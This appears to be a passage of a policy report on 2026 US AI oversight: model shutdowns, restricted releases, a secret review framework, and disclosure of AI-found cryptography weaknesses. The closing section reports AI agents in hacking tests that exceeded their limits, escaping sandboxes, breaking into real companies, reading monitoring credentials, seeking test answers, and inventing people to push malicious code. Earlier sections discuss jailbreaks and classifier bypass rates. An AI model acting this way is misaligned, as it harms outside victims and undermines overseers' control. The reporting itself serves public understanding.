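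At 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive. Export controls let the Commerce Department restrict who may receive sensitive technology, and can apply to foreigners inside the United States as well as to shipments abroad. The directive required Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals everywhere, including its own foreign employees. The company couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

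The government based the directive on national security authorities it already had, not on the June 2 order, whose framework didn't exist yet and would not have bound anyone. Its letter gave Anthropic no details of the concern. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, described the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models.

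Officials had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. On June 30, it acknowledged the exploit code but reported that every other model it tested could write the same code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

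If Anthropic's tests are right, attackers could get elsewhere anything they lost when Fable 5 was withdrawn. However, most of the published technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in calling the jailbreak minor. Officials may also have worried less about this jailbreak than about the next one, because Fable 5's safeguards restricted access to the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself describes as better at hacking than all but the most skilled human experts.

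Anthropic complied but called the directive a misunderstanding. It warned that applying the same standard to every company would stop almost all new releases, because no developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak. Anthropic wants officials to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent and fair process set out in statute, and said this directive did not follow such a process.

### How Anthropic's models came back

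The government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on June 26. It lifted the export controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide on July 1, 19 days after the shutdown. At least one website reported that Fable 5 had returned on June 18 with nationality checks. That conflicts with Anthropic's account and with a correction by Tech Jack Solutions, which noted that Anthropic's status page still listed both models as suspended on June 22.

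Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. It also flags more harmless programming requests than before. If the classifier blocked 99 percent of attempts and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Anthropic relies on other safeguards, such as monitoring, to catch people who keep trying, and says the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker.

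According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. So one part of the Commerce Department praised the same safeguards whose failure had led to the shutdown. The praise and the shutdown may be consistent, since strong safeguards can still have a weakness, but together they show that the government had settled little about how much protection was enough.

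Anthropic also promised to give designated government agencies expanded early access to models and their safeguards, assign staff to work beside government testers, and provide computing power for their research. It said it would warn officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and take part in the government's new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Some of this continued earlier work, and Anthropic did not describe any of it as a condition for lifting the controls.

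Nobody had an agreed way to tell a serious jailbreak from a trivial one, and Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other partners. Their proposed scale has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily someone could find it.

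Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion if weaker models can do the same. A government that adopted such a scale could announce in advance which scores would lead it to act. But it would probably want to set those scores itself, because the companies drafting the scale would benefit if it were lenient.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were offline, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit the release while the administration built its framework, according to a source cited in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Nobody has pointed to a law that obliged OpenAI to agree.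 According to The Information, Sam Altman told staff on June 24 that a limited preview was the best path to a wide release.

The preview began on June 26. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it was starting with trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which sounds as if it only told officials who they were. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that there were around 20 companies and that the government had approved their participation. Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) reported that the government had to clear customers first, and also relayed OpenAI's description of the process, in which the company shared names and the government gave feedback. These accounts are closer than they seem if OpenAI dropped every name that officials objected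 to.

OpenAI's own explanations also differed. Its announcement presented the phased release partly as a precaution, because tests can't capture every way people might use a model. Altman wrote on X that the limited preview was "bad news" and had replaced an open launch planned for the same day. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, did not reach the "Critical" level for hacking. It found bugs in two web browsers and some building blocks for an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself.

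OpenAI said that this kind of government access should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computer networks. The company had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month. The White House cleared the wider launch after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives, according to an Axios report cited in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026). The model went on general release on July 9, 13 days after the preview began.

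| | Mythos Preview | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who restricted it** | Anthropic | The US government | OpenAI, at the government's request |
| **Legal basis** | None needed | Export controls | None cited |
| **When the limits began** | At release in April | June 12, three days after release | June 26, at release |
| **Who had access** | Selected partners | Nobody at first, then some US organisations for Mythos 5 | Around 20 companies |
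| **Could the company refuse?** | It made the decision | No | Legally, yes |
| **General release** | None | July 1, for Fable 5 only | July 9 |

### A framework that the public can't read

The White House said on August 3 that it had completed the framework by its deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. On August 4, officials went through the text with a larger group of companies that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, described that text as the current draft and reported that it was unclear whether the framework was final. The government has since listed a version dated July 31 in court papers, which supports the White House's account, although that version could still be a draft.

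Officials told the companies at the meeting that they would not ask for tests of open-weight models for now, according to Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported this exemption, which does not appear in the June order, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The exemption is strange on safety grounds, since a review before release matters most for models that nobody can withdraw afterwards. But Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had argued that open models strengthen defenders and stop a few companies from controlling the market. A review that delayed such models could also have favoured the largest closed developers.

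The June order classified the test and the threshold, but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that officials still would not "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone. According to Gao, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House asking for its criteria and the grounds for its action against Anthropic.

On September 9, a coalition of 28 organisations asked the president to publish the framework, including groups that seldom agree, such as the free-market Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but wanted to see the framework's standards, requirements and procedures. They argued that sharing it only with the largest companies puts smaller ones at a disadvantage, and that Congress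 needed the text while considering its own rules.

In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell whether the framework prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer would help explain why the administration asked companies in September not to share new models with UK AISI before release.

### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

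On August 7, the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone seek federal records, with some exemptions. Ten days later, the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources, according to a court declaration published by Protect Democracy (2026). The group sued on September 1. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) explained the group's main concern, that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release their products, and which customers could use them, without oversight from Congress or the public.

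In a joint report to the court on September 15, the group narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the terms for companies joining the vulnerability clearinghouse, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the records on the government's legal authority. The government answered on October 30 that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them. The table is based on the list of records described in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

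| Record | Pages | Reasons for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and confidential government advice |
| Draft executive order, dated May 24 | 7 | Confidential government advice, including legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, dated June 25 to September 17 | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

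The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government refused to release the information despite an agreement with the group in September. Bot Mutiny describes a narrower request but no promise to release anything. Both accounts can be right if the two sides agreed on which records the government would look for, since an agency can find a record and still claim that it is exempt from release.

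The list of withheld records describes messages to AI companies about which trusted partners the government had cleared for access before release. The names came from confidential customer lists that companies had sent to the Office of the National Cyber Director. This fits reports that officials approved the customers for GPT-5.6, although the earliest messages could also concern Mythos 5, which some US organisations regained access to on June 26.

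The government's reasons are also open to question. The exemption for national security applies only to classified information, but in August a White House official answered questions about the framework as though it were unclassified. The government may have classified it later, or the official may have been speaking loosely. The government cited only the draft order from May as its legal authority. The order the president eventually signed states that it authorises no licensing requirement. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's claims by early November.

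### Is it a licensing system?

The United States did not license AI models in the summer of 2026, in the sense of requiring companies to get permission before they could legally release them. The June order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, as Tech Times pointed out in *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Anthropic did not need a permit under the order to launch Fable 5 a week later, and OpenAI would have broken no known law by refusing to limit GPT-5.6.

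The best defence of the administration is that it faced a new danger before Congress had written any rules for it. The government used an existing power, export controls, and lifted them within three weeks. OpenAI's limited preview lasted less than two weeks, which is shorter than many formal licensing procedures. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also written by Conner, criticises the administration but accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that presidents may need a temporary power to restrict dangerous models.

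Conner argues that several informal steps can add up to a licence. The government sets the standard for a model, helps choose who gets it early, and influences when the public gets it. After what happened to Anthropic, a company knows what might follow if it refuses a request. Officials also used the language of permission. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that his side had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

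A government request can work like an order if a company fears that refusing will lead to a shutdown. OpenAI postponed general sales by 13 days, while the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 lasted 19 days. By a rough calculation in which every lost day costs the same, a company does better by agreeing to a 13-day delay whenever it thinks refusing carries more than a 68 percent risk of a 19-day shutdown (13 ÷ 19). But withdrawing a product that customers already depend on probably costs more per day than launching it late. If it costs three times as much, a risk of 23 percent is enough (13 ÷ 57). A purely commercial company would therefore often agree to the delay even if officials made no threats, though OpenAI's motives could have been entirely cooperative.

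People with different politics reached similar conclusions. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said the country had been under an "informal" licensing regime, without consistent rules, since Mythos. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a backdoor licensing regime, as Roytburg and Nolan reported. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, told Yicai that companies could not realistically refuse once the White House considered a model a national security risk.

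The critics are probably right about how the system worked for the largest closed developers that summer, and the administration is right about the law. Companies are in some ways worse off under this arrangement than under an open licensing system, which would normally include published criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal. The public is worse off too. Conner imagines the administration giving one political party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the other. He offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, but outsiders could not easily detect it while the list of partners is secret.

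The government is also a customer of AI companies, and disputes over its purchases can make safety work harder. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August, a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on September 25 an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, and that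 the ruling still stood in mid-November. During the case, Anthropic was giving other agencies early access to its models and promising to tell them about weaknesses. A company in that position has reason to fear that the government will use those disclosures against it in court.

### Independent assessors and published criteria

In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed two changes that would keep the June order in place. The first concerns the NSA director, who helps set the threshold and also decides which models pass it. Mingyan Liu, who wrote the proposal, argues that this leaves nobody outside the process with the right expertise to catch a mistake.

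Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These centres, which include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, work for the government under long-term agreements. The agreements restrict outside work, so the centres don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. They also already have secure buildings and technical staff. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they authorise cloud services under the FedRAMP programme.

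Such a centre would be more independent of developers than the auditors in the September accord, but less independent of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would appoint the assessors and already pays them for other work, so a centre might hesitate to contradict the NSA's director. Adding an assessor would also take time, and the government has at most 30 days with a model before trusted partners receive it. Liu acknowledges the delay but considers it manageable because the centres already work with the agencies involved.

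The second change is for NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, in consultation with the NSA and CISA. The criteria would depend on an organisation's function. For example, NIST could require a partner to run critical infrastructure, employ people who can repair the flaws a model finds, and protect its access from thieves. A power company that the government turned down could then see which requirement it did not meet.

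Such criteria might also help smaller organisations. The June order also directs CISA to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to use covered frontier models where appropriate. If officials choose partners from developers' customer lists, they may never consider a hospital that isn't already a customer. If officials published their criteria, the hospital could at least apply. Outsiders would still need the names of the chosen partners to check whether officials had followed the criteria.

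## Telling governments first: the cryptography findings of late 2026

Developers gave some partners early access to models in 2026 so they could repair software before attackers had the same tools. Later that year, models found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and software updates secure. Nobody can repair such a weakness in a few weeks, so Anthropic and OpenAI had a harder choice about whom to tell and when.

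### How coordinated disclosure works

Security researchers who find a flaw in a product usually follow a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The researcher tells the product's maker privately, the maker writes a fix, customers install it, and then the researcher publishes the details. Many researchers set a deadline so the maker can't put off the repair forever. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days.

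Waiting to publish a flaw risks an attacker finding it first. Suppose the chance of this is 10 percent a month. Over three months the risk is 27 percent (1 − 0.9³), which may be acceptable if publishing at once would tell every attacker. Over four years it is more than 99 percent (1 − 0.9⁴⁸), so secrecy is a poor defence if the repair takes that long.

Some flaws affect many software makers at once. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a design flaw in the domain name system, which turns website names into network addresses. The affected makers met in secret and released their fixes together in July. Kaminsky planned to explain the flaw in August, but the details leaked about two weeks after the fixes came out.

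A weakness in widely used cryptography is even harder to fix. Browsers, banks, cars and power grids may all rely on the same algorithm, and no single maker can fix it for everyone. Because the fault is in the mathematics, engineers have to replace the algorithm, and two computers can use the new one only if both support it. Engineers may never be able to replace it on some devices. The NSA pointed out in its advice of December 2, 2026 that the algorithms that check whether a device's software is genuine can be very difficult to update after purchase.

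Replacing an algorithm also doesn't protect messages that someone has already copied. According to the NSA, adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt once they can. The cryptographer Michele Mosca's rule of thumb is to add the number of years the data must stay secret to the number of years the replacement will take. If a hospital must protect its records for 20 years and needs four years to switch, the old algorithm has to remain unbroken for another 24 years, or some records will be exposed.

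Governments were already planning to replace much of today's encryption before AI models made these findings. Quantum computers are still experimental but could one day break it, so the replacement, post-quantum cryptography, uses mathematical problems that should remain hard even for them. NIST has published standards for it, and Britain wants organisations to move their highest-priority systems to it by the end of 2030.

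### The lattice papers of November 30

Anthropic had already published cryptographic findings in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how Anthropic's researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme built to withstand quantum computers, and to improve an attack on a shortened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither result affected any system in production, as the paper noted, so publishing them put no current users at risk.

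The four papers that Anthropic published on November 30 relate more closely to systems that people are installing. They concern lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some lattice problems seem so hard that NIST based its main post-quantum standards on them. According to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, an internal Claude model found the results. One paper describes a new attack that would need a quantum computer, and the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice systems.

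Software had checked the proofs, so there was little doubt that they were correct, but software can't determine what a theorem means for a standard in practical use. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside cryptographers, considered this in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* and concluded that the attack does not break either of the two US standards it examined, one for setting up encrypted connections and one for digital signatures. The panel expected the attack to improve, but still advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography.

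NIST responded on December 3 with a short statement, described in Soghoian's *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026). NIST said it had assessed the research that Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It told organisations to move to those standards faster and promised a faster timetable for retiring the old ones.

| Date in 2026 | Who learned something | What they learned |
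|---|---|---|
| By November 30 | The outside panel | The results, probably before publication |
| November 30 | The public | The four papers |
| December 3 | The public | NIST's confidence in its standards |
| December 3 | Journalists in Britain | The view of the country's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that a more worrying discovery was separate from these papers |

The panel's assessment dates from November and Anthropic published the papers on the last day of that month, so the panel either had them in advance or finished its assessment the same day. It is less clear when NIST and the NCSC first saw them. The timing mattered less in this case, because any cryptographer could read the papers and disagree with the panel. Hostile governments could read them too, but the papers gave them no way to break into a system in use.

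### The weaknesses in cryptography now in use

On December 2, two days after the lattice papers came out, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed separate discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography currently in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and did not name the companies or the algorithms.

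Britain confirmed the discovery the next day. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists that it was new and valid, and "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice research (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse said the NSA should answer questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret.

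On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). They said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that the companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies and the administration had been talking privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption.

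| Date in 2026 | Who learned something | What they learned | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the summer | The NSA and CAISI | The companies' unexpectedly fast progress | VandeHei |
| By December 3 | The NCSC | The discovery, from its US partner | Martin |
| December 2 | The public | AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use | NSA |
| December 3 | The public | Britain considered the discovery new and valid | Martin |
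| December 5 | The public | Anthropic and OpenAI had each found weaknesses | Anthropic |

The two companies' word "weaknesses" can cover flaws of very different severity. According to VandeHei, the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. In a hypothetical example, breaking a cipher takes 2¹²⁸ steps, which would take a computer that does a billion billion steps a second about 11 trillion years. A new method that needs only 2¹⁰⁰ steps would be a huge improvement but would still take about 40,000 years. A later method that needs 2⁸⁰ steps would take two weeks. Cryptographers would worry about the first improvement mainly because it makes the second more likely.

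This helps to explain how the agencies could say there was no immediate threat while the NSA, in separate advice, told operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their switch immediately. The British advice was calmer. Whitehouse told people not to worry about their bank accounts, and the NCSC kept its 2030 deadline, though he stressed it wasn't optional. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

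Other companies knew at least something before the public did. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle endorsed the faster switch on the day the agencies announced it. Soghoian notes that Cloudflare's chief executive said the government or the companies had briefed Cloudflare, without making clear how much detail it received. Organizations such as small hospitals and door-lock makers had to plan from the public statements.

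### The costs of telling the government first

Coordinated disclosure normally starts with telling whoever can fix the flaw. No company could fix this one for everybody, so it made sense to tell a government first. A government can set deadlines for its own networks, warn allies and ask the largest technology companies to act together. The agencies went public within months, which is quick for a change that will take years, and the three companies welcomed the warning, according to VandeHei.

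But the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting American ones. A method that weakens common encryption is useful to the agency as long as other countries keep using the old algorithms. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses, and says only people with access to classified information can answer. The US government has a process for weighing the benefits of keeping a flaw secret against the danger to the public, but he thinks the process is biased.

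He wants NIST, which sets the civilian standards, to speak for the government instead. In its statement of December 3, NIST named no affected algorithms and seemed to express confidence only in regard to the lattice papers. But VandeHei reports that the companies had told CAISI, which is part of NIST, about the private findings. If both accounts are right, part of NIST knew about these findings, but NIST left them out of its public statement, either because it was not free to discuss them or because CAISI had not passed them on.

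Without details, rumours spread online that Anthropic had broken a major cipher, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. The value of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply after the announcement of December 2. The agencies added to the confusion by issuing their warning two days after Anthropic's papers without saying whether the two were connected. Britain clarified the connection a day later.

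Soghoian worries that panic will push organisations into a rushed upgrade, which costs more and can take important systems offline. More detail might help them decide which systems to replace first, but might also show attackers where to look. The lattice disclosure suggests a compromise in which a panel of outside cryptographers could examine the secret findings and publish only its judgement of how serious they are. As Soghoian understands it, the experts who know about the findings have instead promised to say nothing, and could lose access to further information if they speak.

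### The reported request to pause research

On December 3 the New York Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal's account of the story, the agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinates closely with it.

Reuters went further three days later, in a report carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Its two anonymous sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused such research at the NSA's request. One said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's had practically stopped in November. VandeHei also reported a request, but wrote that it was unclear whether every company had complied. According to Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026),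 the agency disputed the reports on December 8 and said it wasn't slowing AI.

The companies' joint statement neither confirms nor denies a pause. The companies say that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, which could describe their current work or their general policy. They also say that they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and that they are adding safeguards to keep those models from helping to develop new attacks. They could do all of this with or without a pause. They then cite Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, for the view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They might have written much the same thing if they had accepted a pause but disliked it.

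Anthropic published its lattice papers while its cryptography research was supposedly on hold. The company may have finished the work before October, or the pause may cover only attacks on algorithms now in use.

The NSA has a reasonable argument for a pause. Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work, VandeHei reports, and the companies largely oversee their own security. New attacks may also help defenders less than new software bugs do, because defenders can patch a bug straight away. Once officials have decided to retire an old algorithm, a second attack on it gives them little more to do but is one more thing that could be stolen.

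Goldwasser made the opposite case in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, from December 2026. She argued for continuing to make discoveries but disclosing them carefully, because nobody can assume they will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports her argument. If they found the same one, a third laboratory could probably find it too, and if they found different ones, many more may remain.

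Research on the replacement algorithms also has to continue. Cryptographers trust an algorithm after many capable people have tried and failed to break it, and the post-quantum standards are still new. If a pause covered research on these standards, the world would have to move quickly to new algorithms while some of the best tools for testing them went unused.

A pause gains little time if foreign developers are close behind, and Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates also hold for cryptography, the pause has used up about two thirds of the lead, though general ability is a rough guide to progress on one kind of mathematics. Even the full 90 days is short compared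 with a switch that Britain expects to last until 2030.

The NSA is also considering longer-lasting rules, according to Reuters. People in the AI industry might need US security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, and the agency would see significant code-breaking results first. Some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own research. Reuters could not determine whether the rules would be formal requirements or who would enforce them, so it's unclear whether a company could refuse. The Fable 5 shutdown in June might make companies reluctant to try.

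Sam Altman sounded content with this arrangement. On a December 6 podcast, he called encryption "a little bit of special case" because of the government's strong interest, and said officials were right to decide how companies do this work and who sees the results. His view is in some tension with the previous day's joint statement, although someone can think the government has the right to decide and still hope it decides differently.

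### Two standing channels

The December disclosures relied largely on private conversations. The government runs a more permanent arrangement for sharing dangerous findings, and the companies run another.

Section 2(d) of the June 2026 order calls for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, a central place to exchange information about software vulnerabilities. This could save a lot of duplicated work. If three companies' models each find the same 1,000 flaws in a free program that volunteers maintain, the volunteers may receive 3,000 reports. A clearinghouse could merge the duplicates, put the most dangerous flaws first and tell the volunteers which ones attackers already use. It would also hold a list of unfixed flaws that attackers would very much want to steal.

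Anthropic promised at the end of June to take part in the clearinghouse, but outsiders have learned little about it since. Protect Democracy asked for the terms on which companies join. In October the government listed 30 records and described none of them as containing those terms. Another agency may hold the terms, or officials may not have finished them. In their December statement, the companies say only that they reported the weaknesses to the US government, and they do not mention the clearinghouse. It would have been an odd place to send the weaknesses, because it is mainly used to get bugs to the people who can patch them.

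In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association from the study of the 2023 pledges, announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in models, threats such as attempts to misuse them, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The study's scores for information sharing don't reflect this agreement, which came after its cut-off date.

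OpenAI and Anthropic both belong to the Forum, so either could have used the agreement to warn the other. They didn't say in their statement whether either did. Google, another member, might have learned of the weaknesses from the Forum, from officials or from its own research. The agreement is voluntary and doesn't cover governments or non-member companies, so a member with a serious finding has to warn most of the people at risk some other way.

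### What competition law lets rivals tell one another

Companies that share safety information are also competitors, and US antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Exchanging information can lead to such an agreement even if no one writes it down. If OpenAI tells Anthropic that it will delay its next model until March, Anthropic can delay its own without falling behind, and customers wait longer for both.

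Sharing technical warnings carries much less antitrust risk. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 then gave companies an explicit antitrust exemption for exchanging information about cyber threats and defences for security purposes. The exemption does not allow them to fix prices, divide up markets, or exchange customer lists or plans for future competition. Congress gave the law an expiry date and let it lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025, so companies can't count on the exemption always being in force.

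Suppose company A discovers a prompt that makes several companies' models help with hacking. It can send its rivals the prompt and a filter that blocks it, since the prompt is plainly a threat and the filter a defence. It should leave out which customers reported the problem and when it will start selling its repaired model. A warning that A's unreleased model is surprisingly good at designing viruses that infect people is harder to classify, because the 2015 law deals with computer security. Ordinary antitrust law may well permit that warning, but A's lawyers would have to judge the risk, which takes time and could make the warning vaguer.

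The Forum's staff can act as go-betweens by collecting reports, removing commercial details and passing on the technical part. Lawyers can attend meetings where rivals talk directly. These precautions reduce the legal risk but also remove information that safety staff might want. For example, rivals could use a launch date to work out how long they have to prepare their defences.

An agreement to stop work is legally riskier than an exchange of warnings. The 2015 exemption covers sharing information and helping one another with security, so it would not obviously protect companies that agreed to pause cryptography research or the training of new models. A company that answers the NSA separately has made no agreement with its rivals. But an official's encouragement doesn't automatically make a joint pause legal. In a 1940 case about oil companies that had propped up gasoline prices, the Supreme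 Court said that officials' tacit approval would have given the companies no immunity. Companies that want to pause together would be safer if a law expressly allowed it.

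## Reporting safety incidents: the 2026 break-ins and the US state laws

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed weaknesses in cryptography that nobody is known to have exploited. Earlier in 2026, several developers had to decide what to disclose after their models broke into real computer systems during hacking tests. California already had a law on reporting AI incidents, but state officials concluded that it did not cover the best-known case.

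### How the break-ins came to light

On July 16, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with their usual filters switched off. It kept them in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no access to the internet. The models found a way out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

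The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. The groups said about 1,200 agents found a message board that agents were using to communicate, and 700 joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

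OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on July 23 and had found three break-ins by the next day. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real company's database. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. Neither of the first two victims Anthropic reached had noticed the break-in.

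The search missed a fourth case, from January, which Anthropic found in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures, but by September 9 it had concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

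Meta disclosed a case on August 5. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests in Anthropic's cases, had accidentally given a Meta model internet access. Anthropic had told Irregular about its cases nine days before Meta's announcement, which may have helped Meta find this one. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and questioned whether Meta's containment and monitoring were adequate.

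Google knew of three cases in July but did not disclose them until the Wall Street Journal asked, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted in September. Google said the cases did not warrant public disclosure because its model had not harmed the companies and had stopped each time it determined that the target was real.

UK AISI, which tests models for the British government, also had an incident. Unlike the companies, it had deliberately given the models internet access, according to its *Incident Report*. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI has found no resulting harm.

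| Who ran the test | When it happened | When the public learned of it | Whom the tester informed | Who discovered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** (Hugging Face) | June to July 2026 | July 16, and OpenAI's role on July 21 | Hugging Face, law enforcement and other authorities | Hugging Face |
| **OpenAI** (a German website) | May 2026 | About September, from Reuters | Unclear | Unclear |
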